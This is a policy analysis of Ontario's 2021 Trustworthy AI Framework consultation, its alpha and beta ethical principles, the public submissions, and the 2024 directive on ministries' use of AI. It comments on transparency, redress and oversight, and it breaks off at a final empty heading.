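# Ontario's 2021 Trustworthy AI Framework consultation, its beta principles and the rules that followed

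## The six ethical principles, from the alpha draft to the beta version

The government of Ontario, Canada's most populous province, runs or funds hospitals, schools, universities, social assistance, highways and policing. By 2021, AI had already reached several of these services. *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a submission from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the province's independent privacy regulator, gives examples. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto used a machine learning model (software that derives statistical rules from past data) to predict how many patients would arrive at its emergency department on a given day. Police forces were exploring facial recognition. Some remote university exams used software that monitored students' webcams and mouse movements for signs of cheating.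 The province had worked with outside partners on counting the people in cars in its toll lanes, and it offered a chatbot to businesses looking for grants.

Privacy, human rights and administrative law applied to all of this, but Ontario had no rule written for AI. The federal government had one, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect on 1 April 2019 and covers federal institutions. Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021) describes the Law Commission of Ontario's finding that the directive was still the only framework of its kind in the country two years later. The commission, which is the province's independent law reform agency, warned that systems for deciding benefits, recognising faces and assisting criminal courts were under-regulated or unregulated.

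The federal Directive was the obvious model. It applies to any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. Departments complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system they plan to use at one of four impact levels. Higher levels carry heavier duties, but some duties apply at every level. Slaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Making* (2021) lists notice to affected people, employee training and human intervention as examples. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission to Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) adds checks on data quality, a meaningful explanation for the person affected and information about how to challenge the decision. At the top two levels, departments must also publish a plain-language account of how the system works and supports the decision, the results of any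 audits and a description of the training data. The Directive leaves out criminal justice, which is a large omission, but it at least gives federal officials a set procedure and specific duties.

Ontario's own work began with a consultation on a digital and data strategy in 2019. The Law Commission of Ontario notes that a discussion paper from that consultation already named bias and discrimination as risks of "data-driven practices". In 2020 the Ontario Digital Service, the government's in-house unit for online services, posted drafts of six ethical principles and a set of transparency guidelines on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and revise code. The province also kept a public catalogue of the algorithms it used, but ministries did not have to add to it. In March 2021 it listed eight tools, including a COVID self-assessment. On 30 April 2021 the government released the finished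 Digital and Data Strategy, in which it promised a digital economy "powered by ethical artificial intelligence".

### An alpha draft in 2020, a beta version in January 2022

The Digital Service borrowed the terms alpha and beta from software development, where an alpha is a first rough version and a beta is a later test version. The introduction to the alpha draft of the Government of Ontario's *Principles for Ethical Use* says the team was "in the early days of bringing these principles to life". It asks readers to adopt as much as they can and gives a staff member's email address for comments. The team had surveyed ethical principles from the United States, the European Union and research consortiums, and wrote that its own filled a gap in specificity left by the federal principles. That may be a fair comparison with the federal principles, but the alpha draft is much vaguer than the federal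 Directive, which has a questionnaire and four levels.

The province posted an anonymised summary of readers' comments on GitHub. Most of the comments were about the principles. One was about the companion transparency guidelines, which the principles refer readers to for more on plain-language explanation. The commenter saw no contradiction between the two drafts, but enough overlap to wonder why the province kept them separate. In autumn 2021 the guidelines, unlike the principles, were still in alpha, and the province was planning another round of consultation on them.

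Ontario released the beta principles in January 2022, some seven months after its public consultation of 7 May to 4 June 2021 closed. The consultation was about three short draft commitments ("No AI in secret" is the best known), and the alpha was the only version of the principles then in public. The province later set out both the consultation and the beta principles on a single web page, the Government of Ontario's *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*. An action plan that began in September 2021, the Open Government Partnership's *Guide implementation of Ontario's Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation*, describes the beta as "currently unreleased" and lists its publication on GitHub as a milestone. The best evidence for the release date is a law-firm article of 28 January 2022, *No Longer Can Be Ignored*, in which Christiaen (2022)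 wrote that the province had released the beta principles "earlier this month".

The province has since taken down the beta text. Its old address now shows a general page about the framework, which points to a newer set of six principles in the 2024 directive. A saved copy of the earlier page includes the beta's introduction, the Law Commission's 2024 submission quotes two passages from the principles, and Christiaen's article summarizes each of the six beta principles in one line. The alpha draft is the fuller record for everything else, so the account below relies mainly on it.

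### What the principles required, and what readers made of them

The most basic complaint was that the alpha draft did not make clear what the principles covered. It used the abbreviations AI and ML without spelling them out or defining them. "Automated decision" was even harder to interpret. One commenter raised the case of a ministry whose software computes a risk score for each person before an official decides, and pointed out that without a clearer definition, people building such systems could not tell whether the principles applied to them. The beta version replaced "data-driven technologies" with "data-enhanced technologies", which changed the term without defining it. A change to the first principle did somewhat more to clarify what the principles covered.

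Under that principle, "transparent and explainable", the drafters wanted the public to know which algorithms the government used and to have them explained in plain language, because people cannot hold anyone to account for a system they have never heard of. When a system made an automated decision about an individual, the draft called for meaningful information about its logic, significance and likely consequences, in wording almost identical to that of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A commenter found the sentence too long and suggested a replacement built around "a meaningful explanation", much of which the province adopted. In the beta wording that the Law Commission of Ontario quotes, the explanation covers what the decision was, how the government reached it and what follows from it. It applies when automation is used to "make or assist with decisions", so it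 now covers the risk score. The province also removed the words "about humans", which addresses a concern that they would exclude decisions about companies. However, the commenter had wanted explanations "provided", while the beta wording only has them "made available" and meaningful to "the person requesting it", and a person who does not know that a computer was involved is unlikely to request one.

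"Good and fair" was the broadest of the six. Under the alpha draft, designers, policy makers and developers were to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life. These values included dignity, privacy, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights. The drafters said they had deliberately left "good" and "fair" vague so that developers would think about everyone a system affected, directly or indirectly. Commenters doubted that this would work. They questioned how a developer could build an app that reflects social justice, and how many designers know what the recognised labour rights are. They asked for examples, such as testing the data for bias, testing decisions for unintended outcomes and carrying out an algorithmic impact assessment.

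The beta passage leaves out the hard items, namely freedom, diversity, social justice and labour rights, and adds civil liberties to the things to respect. It also no longer mentions designers, policy makers and developers, and describes how "data enhanced technologies should be designed and operated" without specifying by whom.

Commenters also raised a sharper, legal objection to the same principle. Privacy, equality and freedom from discrimination are duties under human rights statutes, privacy law and the constitution, not values that an Ontario ministry may weigh against others, and commenters warned against confusing the two. They suggested that the province refer to the laws by name and start from compliance before adding further safeguards. The quoted beta passage does neither. It still lists human rights alongside "democratic values" as things the technologies "should" respect. This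 matters in practice because an official who reads non-discrimination as one value among several may think it open to trade-offs that the law does not permit.

The third principle, "safe", had one of the strongest demands in the draft. Systems were to be robust and secure throughout their lives, with continual assessment of the risks. Designers and developers were to settle on safeguards by the time of deployment and build them in, such as the capacity for a human to make the determination or for the system to be halted completely. Commenters could not see what danger would call for a halt. One proposed separate definitions (robust meaning free of errors and resilient to different inputs, secure meaning protected against attack and tampering, safe meaning no threat to anyone's physical security or health) and thought the principle mattered most for things like self-driving cars and medical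 devices. This seems too narrow for a government, because somebody should also be able to switch off a benefits system that wrongly refuses thousands of people, even though it injures nobody physically. But the drafters caused the confusion. They explained the safety principle mostly in terms of bias in training data, and they described decisions in need of correction as "no longer agreeable", which one reader rightly called weak. Christiaen's summary of the beta describes this principle as being about safeguards that keep a system operating as intended. It doesn't mention a halt, though a single line is thin evidence that the province dropped it.

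The "Accountable and responsible" principle came closest to being auditable. It required that a person, group or organisation be identified before deployment to answer for the system's outcomes. Peer reviewers or auditors were to examine systems periodically for biases that had emerged. Any use of AI to make decisions about individuals required a process for redress.

Commenters found a gap in each of these three. If a whole organisation is responsible, its members may each assume that someone else will act, so one commenter wanted a single accountable individual, such as the head of a department. "Periodically" could mean every month or every ten years. The redress clause was the oddest, because its stated purpose was "to better understand how a given decision was made", whereas redress ordinarily means getting a wrong decision put right. A commenter asked whether the drafters meant understanding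 a decision, challenging it, or both. Going by Christiaen's summary, the beta version left the first two gaps open. It makes organisations that deploy AI accountable, not a named individual, and it calls for peer review or audit "regularly", which is no more specific than "periodically". The summary does not mention redress. The beta version does seem to have adopted one small edit that a commenter suggested. The alpha draft held people to the "above principles", which left out the two that came after, and Christiaen's summary has "the other principles" instead.

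Under the "human centric" principle, systems were to be developed with human users as the main consideration. Whoever built a system was to evaluate its direct and indirect effects on those users, plan for unintended outcomes (up to removing the algorithm) and keep a human in the loop. The "user" could be the official who works with the tool, a person typing into a chatbot, or someone whose data the system processes but who never touches it. Their interests can conflict. A screening tool might save a caseworker an hour by giving applicants less chance to make their case, and putting "the user" first doesn't resolve that conflict without specifying which user. A commenter asked for examples covering all three. Another complaint was that the principle seemed to assume software that makes decisions, when much of what governments use only flags or sorts cases for a human.

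The beta version makes one clear gain here, as Christiaen quotes it as calling for design "with a clearly articulated public benefit". Critics can use that wording to hold a ministry to account. A commenter had pointed to the principles of Digital Nations, an international group of governments, under which a public body should start from a clear user need and a public benefit and publish both. However, the alpha drafters had called human-centred design "needed", while the beta only encourages it, according to Christiaen's summary.

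The last principle, "sensible and appropriate", was a reminder that a system for one sector may be wrong for another. Developers were to consult experts in both technology and ethics, and to consider by-products such as environmental and social effects. One commenter found this vague and no substitute for the federal impact assessment, and asked whether the drafters meant AI that helps decide on development permits or the energy that AI consumes. The draft's worst legal error was also in this principle, which said that systems "should align with" the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, misnamed the "Canadian Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms". The Charter is part of the constitution and binds every provincial government, so, as one reader pointed out, systems have to comply with it, "not just" align. Neither the summary of the beta nor the quoted passages show a correction.

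Adopting the principles was voluntary. The Government of Ontario had encouraged readers of the alpha draft to adopt "as much of the principles as possible", but in the beta introduction it asked organisations only to "consider to what degree" they could adopt them. Neither version came with a deadline, a form to complete or an office to check compliance, and the Open Government Partnership plan acknowledged in September 2021 that the guidance had "no clear implementation roadmaps". Christiaen, reading the beta on behalf of businesses, found it "broad and open to expansive interpretation" and of little practical use, but took some comfort that the province was still asking for feedback.

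## The 2021 consultation and what the submissions asked for

The Ontario Digital Service ran its consultation from 7 May to 4 June 2021. People could fill in an online survey, email a submission or question staff at virtual events. At a civic technology meetup early in the process, Bihari and Scarfone presented the plan for the service in *A framework for trustworthy AI use in Ontario* and asked the audience to help identify "key actions". The province wrote in the Open Government Partnership's *Action plan* (2021) that 30 groups took part, that it held five public meetings and that a panel of six people from outside government oversaw the process. It also admitted that it had not reached some populations.

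The consultation took place online during the pandemic, so it was likely to miss people such as the clients of the University of Windsor's legal aid clinic. As Law Times reported in *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework*, the clinic's Lilian Bahgat said that Ontario's push to digitalize courts and tribunals had left most of its clients behind because they had unstable data plans and little access to technology.

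### Three commitments, nine possible actions and a survey

The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021) page still lists a problem, a "future success statement" and three potential actions for each of the province's draft commitments. For "No AI in secret", the problem was that people cannot trust AI, or challenge its biases, if they do not know the government is using it. Success would mean that the government was open about using algorithms to process applications, and that people had a right to contest a decision "if an error is made".

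Under "AI use Ontarians can trust", the province identified a need for rules to protect individual rights. It wanted guardrails in place before anyone used a system, with more rules for riskier uses. It would consider this goal met once it had assessed the risks of AI in its services and limited the harm through "a robust framework of world-leading best practices". "AI that serves all Ontarians" addressed the danger that AI would reinforce discrimination, expand harmful surveillance or threaten privacy. The province would consider this goal met when AI served the public good and anyone who wanted an alternative process could have one.

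Survey respondents ranked the three actions under each commitment from most to least important:

| Commitment | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | Give people rights to address bias, such as rights to plain language, to contest and to opt out | Tell people when they are dealing with a machine or when an algorithm makes a decision about them | Explain how Ontario collects data for use in algorithms |
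| AI use Ontarians can trust | Test algorithms continuously for bias and risk, and check whether they need audits or human oversight | Recommend updates to Ontario's rules, laws and guidance, including whether to take a risk-based approach | Assess whether to use an algorithmic assessment tool |
| AI that serves all Ontarians | Require organisations to mitigate harms, for example through rules on data sets and documentation | Assess whether to prohibit AI where vulnerable populations are at extremely high risk | Develop a standard for "trustworthy AI" and certify vendors against it |

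The rankings could not have shown how many respondents wanted legislation, because none of the nine actions was to pass a law. The closest was to recommend updates to "rules, laws and guidance", and the province had already said on the consultation page that it would start with guidelines. Some of the other actions also committed the province to little. For example, it proposed to "assess whether to use" an assessment tool two years after the federal government had made one mandatory.

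The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2021) reproduces the draft actions, including a "right to explainability" in the action on addressing bias. On the province's results page, this became a right to plain language. That right is weaker, because a ministry can tell people in plain language that a computer scored their application without telling them why the score was low.

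The rankings deserve little weight. *Developing Ontario's Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey Dataset* (Ontario Digital Service, 2022) describes the survey as open and anonymous, so the respondents were self-selected. The province warns on the data file's page, *Responses to Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey* (Ontario Digital Service, 2022), that unclear questions may have made some of the last rankings unreliable. If the survey took the commitments in order, the rankings for the third are the most doubtful. None of these pages gives the number of respondents, and the province's summary gives only the order of the actions, so readers can't tell a narrow lead from a wide one. The file is about 27 kilobytes, too small to hold many thousands of people's answers.

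The province was also slow to release the data. The catalogue entry for the Ontario Digital Service's *Survey results* (2021), last validated in July 2021, lists them as under review and unavailable. The September action plan described the raw data as already available, but the catalogue gives the file's public release date as 1 December 2022.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association refused to rank the actions because it thought all of them were necessary and worried that the province would drop whatever came second or third. The Canadian Association of Research Libraries (CARL, 2021) ranked them but said the government should implement them all.

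### Legislation or guidelines

The written submissions are better evidence of what informed critics wanted. Seven of them, from public bodies, advocacy groups and research institutes, together address most of the issues. Five called for legislation.

The Law Commission of Ontario's *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021) makes the fullest argument for a statute. A statute would give every body within its scope the same duties, and the government could not change it without legislative and public review. The commission also thought that the rights at stake called for this degree of legal accountability. It accepted ethical guidelines as a supplement, but considered them too unspecific and too reliant on voluntary compliance to prevent harm by themselves. That description fits the alpha principles. The commission wanted the statute to define AI, regulate by risk, allow the government to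 prohibit some technologies, and provide for remedies and independent oversight.

Legislation is also the first of twelve actions in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021), which the commission sent ten days after the deadline. Until a law was in force, it wanted the government to proceed cautiously, especially in services that affect vulnerable communities. The Human Rights Commission acknowledged that the Law Commission's work had informed its list.

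The Canadian Civil Liberties Association called a framework of principles a significant first step, but thought rules and guidance inadequate "without the force of law behind them". In its *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021), the Ontario Nonprofit Network, which speaks for the province's 58,000 nonprofits, wanted legal guardrails above all in programs that people receive by right, such as social assistance and health care. CARL asked for the most sweeping change, a statute that would give each citizen ownership of their data, with "severe, crippling penalties" for breaches of the law.

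Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, asked the province to clarify how its AI plans fitted with existing privacy and administrative law, and with the private-sector privacy law it was then considering. The commissioner did not ask for an AI statute. In the open letter that accompanied the submission, Kosseim (2021), in *Consultation*, wrote that automated government decisions pose "serious challenges to access, privacy, and other human rights". But the submission itself keeps to general considerations and accepts guidelines as an important early step. It also points out that some of the necessary duties already existed. Ontario's privacy law required institutions to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and officials had long been expected to give reasons under administrative law.

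Two Toronto research institutes were the outright sceptics about conventional regulation. The Vector Institute, funded by the province, the federal government and industry sponsors, promotes AI research and its adoption by industry. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, at the University of Toronto, studies the social effects of technology. Their joint *Response to Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) warned that conventional rules might be "ineffectual or even counterproductive" for a technology that changes so fast. The institutes still wanted a legal framework, one that would encourage independent private bodies to certify AI systems.

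Their point about speed is a good argument against writing technical detail into a statute. It is a weaker argument against having a statute at all, because the Law Commission had proposed both legislation and regulations, and a government can amend regulations without going back to the legislature.

### Which systems and which institutions

The consultation paper used both "AI" and "algorithm" without making clear which the framework would cover. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario explained the difference with the example of software that checks a benefit application against fixed criteria, which runs an algorithm but probably isn't AI. A framework limited to AI would leave this software out, even though a wrong refusal hurts the applicant just as much, while one for all algorithms would cover a lot of ordinary statistical work. The commissioner saw a case for either scope,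 as long as everyone understood which one the province had chosen.

The Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute advised the province not to look for an all-purpose definition. New York City's attempt to regulate its automated decision systems had largely failed, they wrote, because the participants could not agree on what such a system was. They suggested testing the framework on a few well-defined, high-stakes government decisions. The Law Commission of Ontario concluded from New York's experience that a public consultation on AI fails unless the public first learns enough about AI to take part.

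The dispute over which institutions the framework should cover mattered more. School boards, police services and children's aid societies are not ministries, and the Law Commission of Ontario observed that outside the province, municipalities and local bodies like these had deployed some of the riskiest systems. It wanted one framework for all governments, agencies, courts and tribunals under provincial jurisdiction. Unlike the federal directive, this framework would also cover criminal justice tools, such as those for facial recognition, predictive policing, bail and sentencing.

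The Ontario Human Rights Commission cited a 2020 review for the Minister of Education, which found that the Peel District School Board, west of Toronto, had used an algorithm to vet people applying to be teachers. The algorithm selected candidates who resembled those the board had successfully hired before, and so appeared to screen out qualified racialized candidates. If a board has favoured one group in the past, software that selects similar candidates will go on favouring that group, even if nobody intends it to. The commission described a similar problem in policing, where a risk score that counts how often the police have stopped someone will rate racially profiled people as more dangerous because they are stopped more often.

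A framework that covered only ministries would not have applied to the Peel board. Reevely (2021), in *To set rules for AI in government*, raised the same problem that September, when the province was due to announce its rules. Contractors and arm's-length bodies provide so many public services that it was unclear what "government work" meant.

### Freeze first, or learn from live systems

The Law Commission of Ontario made its boldest demand first. It wanted Ontario to promise not to buy, operate or deploy any high-risk AI until a comprehensive framework was in force. To say what counted as high-risk, it attached a list from the law that the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, had proposed in April 2021. The list covers uses of AI in eight areas:

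- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the administration of justice

The Law Commission noted that some entries, such as migration and credit scoring, did not apply to a provincial government. It added others, including child welfare investigations, housing decisions and fraud detection.

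The European proposal set stricter requirements for the systems on this list but did not ban them; it had a separate, shorter list of prohibited practices. So the Law Commission was using the list for a tougher purpose than its drafters had. Because the promise covered using systems as well as buying them, Ontario would have had to stop any that were already running. The freeze makes much better sense for new systems, because the European list includes software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, which nobody should switch off without a replacement ready.

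The Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute thought the list itself was a mistake because the Europeans had picked out whole domains, such as education and employment, where decisions matter a lot to individuals but AI does not necessarily create a high risk of bad outcomes on a large scale. They wanted evidence from real use, so they preferred regular audits of deployed systems to exhaustive one-time reviews beforehand. They suggested pilots in policing, health and criminal justice, which overlap heavily with the areas the Law Commission wanted to freeze.

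The two sides disagreed about whether a government can judge the risks of a system before using it. The Law Commission's evidence came from the United States, where courts and police had adopted such tools before comprehensive regulation and an "extraordinary backlash" had followed. The Peel case partly supports each side. An audit comparing the race of applicants with the race of those selected would probably have exposed the problem, but only after candidates had lost their chance at a job. Finding the problem that late is perhaps tolerable when the school board can reconsider the candidates, but much less so when a system has helped to keep someone in jail or take a child from a family.

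Impact assessments and audits are compatible. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted published impact assessments as a legal precondition for using AI, and mandatory audits afterwards. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario explained that an early assessment can become outdated. For example, the police might get approval to use facial recognition in high-security facilities and later extend it to general surveillance, where the risks are different. A change of purpose or a drop in effectiveness should therefore trigger a new assessment.

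The institutes raised a problem that the other submissions mostly left out. Researchers have shown that a system cannot in general satisfy every definition of fairness at once. If a tool screens benefit applications from two groups, and one group has a higher share of eligible applicants, its designers can try to give eligible people in both groups the same chance of approval, or to make approvals equally likely to be correct in both. An imperfect tool usually can't do both. The Law Commission hoped for "bias-free AI systems", but a system that is free of bias by every definition may be impossible. Because somebody has to choose which errors to equalise, there is good reason to make that choice in public.

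Other submissions asked for tighter restrictions. CARL suggested a moratorium, or extremely limited use, until the public understood the threats, and rejected the risk-based approach because it thought citizens' rights should come first. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association supported a risk-based approach but wanted to ban the highest-risk uses, including police use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. It asked the province to consult Indigenous, Black and other communities that face systemic discrimination before deciding what counted as "extremely high risk".

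The submissions also disagreed about ownership. The institutes hoped private certification would become a new industry, while ONN wanted a public body to own the technology and its data, as with parks and schools. The civil liberties group warned that standards are often too weak when written by the companies that must follow them.

### Registers, errors and oversight

The submissions disagreed much less about openness. The Law Commission of Ontario called for mandatory disclosure of impact assessments and a mandatory register, a government website that documents every AI system in use. The Ontario Human Rights Commission wanted a similar public catalogue that would explain each system's purpose, the information it collects and the steps taken against discrimination. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario considered knowledge that a system exists "only a first step". It said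 the government should also publish evidence that each system achieves its purpose, and that people should be able to call for an end to those that don't.

The commissioner also noticed that the draft actions tied the right to challenge a decision to bias. A decision can also be wrong because of faulty data, a programming mistake or a bad approach to the problem, and the person affected may not know which. The commissioner therefore wanted people to be able to contest any inaccuracy. The province's success statement already used the word "error", so this change would mostly have made the drafts consistent. The commissioner also wanted people to be able to challenge the use of a system that makes no errors, for example one that enables more surveillance.

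The Canadian Civil Liberties Association proposed rights to human intervention and to opt out of automated processing, with exceptions that included automated decision-making "prescribed by law". Since governments write the laws, this exception could remove most of the protection against automated decisions by government. CARL took the firmer position that nobody who opts out should lose the service.

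Rights like these depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong and having time to complain. The Ontario Human Rights Commission wanted an independent body that would ensure continuing audits for discrimination and have the power to address systemic problems. It also wanted a channel for whistleblowers. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario supported both ideas, but wanted the province to work out how a new oversight scheme would fit with the existing watchdogs. The commissioner also proposed a fourth commitment, devoted to accountability, under which each institution would record who had signed off on its risk assessments and appoint someone to oversee its use of AI and serve as a public contact.

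### What the province said it heard

The Government of Ontario published its findings under the heading "What we heard", and much of the list matches the submissions. It includes an inventory of systems, definitions of key terms, human review, regular audits, independent review, a way to challenge unfair decisions, and alternatives to AI services without a loss of quality. In the Open Government Partnership's *People Focused Refinement of Ontario's Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms Inventory*, the province also reported that people were interested in more detail about its systems, "and even source code".

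The listed findings do not mention legislation. The closest are a wish for "clear rules, processes, and tools" and a wish to check that the government is "following our own rules". A ministry could satisfy both with an internal policy.

The omission is odd because the province plainly read the submissions that asked for a law. It opened its findings on each commitment with an unattributed quotation. The first, on why transparency matters, is almost word for word from the Law Commission of Ontario. The second is the third action on the Ontario Human Rights Commission's list, and it begins "Set out in the legislation and Framework". Apart from the survey action on updating "rules, laws and guidance", this is the only place on the page where the idea of an AI law comes up. (The third quotation, which praises AI as a way to understand the needs of vulnerable people, comes from none of these seven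 submissions.)

The summary combines survey comments, meetings and submissions, so it may omit the subject because few people outside these organisations raised it. But the summary includes a request that the province create incentives for companies to develop ethical tools, so it was not limited to the most common demands. It also leaves out requests to freeze high-risk AI, to cover police, courts and municipalities, and to protect whistleblowers.

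Legislation was the most serious omission because the other requests need it to be binding. A ministry can withdraw a right to contest that exists only in its own guidelines. In the Government of Ontario's *Summary* of the action plan that followed, the minister promised ethical principles, an inventory and work on risk assessment, but no bill.

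## The 2024 directive for ministries and provincial agencies

When the consultation closed, the Government of Ontario promised that in fall 2021 it would share actions under each of its three commitments. Together, these actions would form its AI framework. The directive that bound ministries took effect three years later, on 1 December 2024.

### From promises to rules

The province set out its next steps in an action plan, which it sent on 7 September 2021 to the Open Government Partnership, an international organisation whose members make public pledges about openness. The plan had two commitments, both due to end in April 2022.

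The province was to put the ethical principles and transparency guidelines into practice by publishing the beta principles, writing AI guidance into existing government rules, consulting the public again and posting an adoption plan. It was also to improve the public catalogue of algorithms. Staff were to survey the catalogue's users, research what people wanted from it and publish the results. In the last month, they were to "commit to making reasonable adjustments", so the province could have met every milestone without changing the catalogue.

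Little of this work is documented. The province released the beta principles in January 2022, but it is unclear how many of the other seven milestones it met. On its pages for the first and second commitments, the Open Government Partnership lists the inception report, an early review of the plan, as "Not available".

The minister's message that accompanied the plan also said the government would develop a way to assess risk and look for ways to help the public "understand and challenge" decisions made by AI. Of the two, the Directive includes only the risk assessment.

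Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, asked in a 2021 submission whether the commitments would cover the police. Reevely reported that the Ontario Provincial Police and the Toronto police had both used Clearview AI, a company that collected billions of images of people without their consent and made the images searchable by face. Scassa also asked about private firms that use AI to recruit staff for a ministry.

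Scassa now chairs the province's AI Expert Working Group, which advises on the framework. The Government of Ontario lists nine members, including four professors, the chief operations and finance officer of the Vector Institute, an intellectual property lawyer and people from technology companies. Going by their biographies, none works for a legal clinic, a human rights body or a civil liberties group. The province describes the group's role but not its recommendations, so outsiders can't judge its influence on the Directive.

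### What the Directive requires

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* is a directive of the Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers that sets rules for how the Ontario government runs itself. The committee's directives bind civil servants, but the legislature does not vote on them and the committee can change them on its own. The AI directive has no penalties, and no outside body can enforce it.

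The Directive applies to all ministries and provincial agencies. It does not cover hospitals, school boards, municipalities or children's aid societies, so it would not have applied to the Peel school board's hiring algorithm. On Scassa's question about the police, the Directive appears to cover the Ontario Provincial Police, which belongs to a ministry, but not the Toronto police, which is a municipal service.

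The directive covers AI systems that officials in ministries and agencies buy, build or find on the public internet, and it applies when they develop policy as well as when they make decisions. However, its definition of AI, which follows the OECD's, includes only systems that make inferences from their input. It probably excludes software that checks a benefit application against fixed criteria, an example the privacy commissioner gave in 2021. The directive also leaves it to separate guidance to explain how the rules apply to systems that were already running in December 2024.

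Anyone in a ministry who wants to use AI must go through five steps:

1. Document the problem that AI is supposed to solve, and determine whether using AI is justified.
2. Identify the risks.
3. Assess the risks and set a risk level.
4. Apply controls in proportion to that level.
5. Monitor the system, and update the assessment and controls when necessary.

Ontario's directive is much less specific than the federal directive, which sets duties for each of four impact levels. Ontario's text doesn't name the levels or list the controls. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes two supporting documents that contain some of the detail. The AI Playbook explains how to meet each requirement, and ministries fill in the AI Workbook for each project they propose. A steering committee of executives reviews the workbook and endorses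 the project, and a council of IT leaders then approves it.

Each year, ministries must report their uses of AI and the risks they have found to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which administers the Directive. That ministry reports in turn to the Management Board. The public gets a list of the uses, but ministries do not have to publish their risk assessments. Agencies set up their own approval processes, publish their own lists and report to the ministry that oversees them.

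When members of the public deal directly with AI, such as a chatbot, or when AI plays a part in a decision that directly affects them, the ministry or agency must also disclose that it uses AI and give people an accessible way to ask about it.

A ministry or agency can ask for an exemption from all or part of the Directive in "exceptional circumstances". It must consult the responsible ministry and make a written business case to the Management Board, which decides. The Directive also lists approving exemptions among the duties of the Board's secretary, but does not explain how the two approvals relate. The Directive does not require the government to tell the public about an exemption. The officials who maintain the Directive must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by December 2026.

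### The new principles beside the beta version

The Directive has six principles of its own, and most have a clear counterpart in the beta version:

| Beta principle | Closest principle in the Directive |
|---|---|
| Transparent and explainable | Transparent, with meaningful explanations of decisions |
| Good and fair | Human rights affirming and non-discriminatory |
| Safe | Safe, secure and privacy protective |
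| Accountable and responsible | Accountable and responsible |
| Human centric | Of benefit to the people of Ontario |
| Sensible and appropriate | Justified and proportionate, reliable and valid |

The Directive fixes several faults that readers had found in the alpha draft, the Government of Ontario's *AI Principles*. The human rights principle now cites the Ontario Human Rights Code and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which the alpha draft had misnamed. Officials must consider both the people who interact with a system and the people its results affect, whereas the alpha draft referred to a "user" without defining the term. One commenter had wanted a single accountable person, and the Directive comes close to this by making each deputy minister, the top civil servant in a ministry, responsible for ensuring that the ministry follows it.

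The most valuable addition is that AI use must be justified and proportionate. Officials must start from a problem, not a technology they want to try, and use AI only for a well-defined purpose. Showing that a particular problem calls for AI is harder than meeting the beta version's requirement of "a clearly articulated public benefit", since a ministry can claim some public benefit for almost any chatbot. The first of the five steps also makes this principle a duty, which gives officials grounds to reject a project before anyone buys anything.

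Other protections became weaker. The beta version called for regular peer review or audit, whereas the Directive calls for "ongoing human oversight" and does not mention audits of AI systems. The Directive also omits the alpha draft's reference to environmental effects.

The safety principle is now almost entirely about protecting data. In *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (2026), a joint letter to the head of the civil service, the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the privacy commissioner contrast this with their broader view of safety, which includes physical and mental health and economic security. The alpha draft had asked developers to include a way to halt a system completely. The Directive gives an explicit power to stop something only to the chief information security officer, who can act against an imminent security risk. That power would not obviously cover a benefits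 system that wrongly refused thousands of people.

The Directive provides a weaker right to an explanation than the beta version, which called for an explanation of the decision itself. The Directive's heading includes the phrase "meaningful explanations of decisions", but the text below it only offers information about how a service uses AI. The binding requirements don't mention explanations of individual decisions.

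### Challenging a decision

The province retreated most clearly on redress. The alpha draft had called for a redress process. Under the Directive, people can "raise concerns" about AI and ask for information, but this "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions". Existing appeals still apply.

The province's website changed in the same direction. On the page that introduced the beta principles, the government described its third priority as a guarantee of processes "to challenge decisions made with the use of AI". On the current page, it promises processes "to learn more about decisions" instead.

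The Directive's introduction warns about over-reliance on software's results, which it calls "automation bias". For example, a busy caseworker might refuse a man social assistance because software trained on past cases marked his application as probably ineligible.

The Directive might have helped the applicant before he applied, because the ministry should have asked whether it needed the software, assessed the risk of wrong refusals and put controls in place, perhaps a second check by a person. But he has no right to see that assessment, so he can't find out whether the ministry did this well.

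The Directive gives an applicant very little once he has been refused. The ministry must disclose that the program uses AI, but a general notice on a website may be enough, because the Directive doesn't require the refusal letter to mention it. He can ask how the program uses AI, but the ministry could answer by describing the software without explaining why it marked his file. He has no right under the Directive to opt out, to have another person reconsider his case or to have an error corrected.

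He needs an existing appeal process for that. Social assistance has one, which starts with an internal review and can go on to the Social Benefits Tribunal. This remedy may be all he needs, since the tribunal can decide whether he qualifies without working out what the software did. It works much less well when the same fault affects many people, because each of them has to appeal separately. Those who don't know that software was involved, or who give up after the first refusal, get no remedy. Where the law provides no appeal for a service, the Directive doesn't provide one either.

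The Directive doesn't require a ministry to have a person review a refusal when the applicant asks. The drafters had some reason for caution, because a cabinet directive can't give a tribunal new powers and a second appeal route beside the existing one could confuse people, but neither reason explains why this requirement is missing.

### The published list

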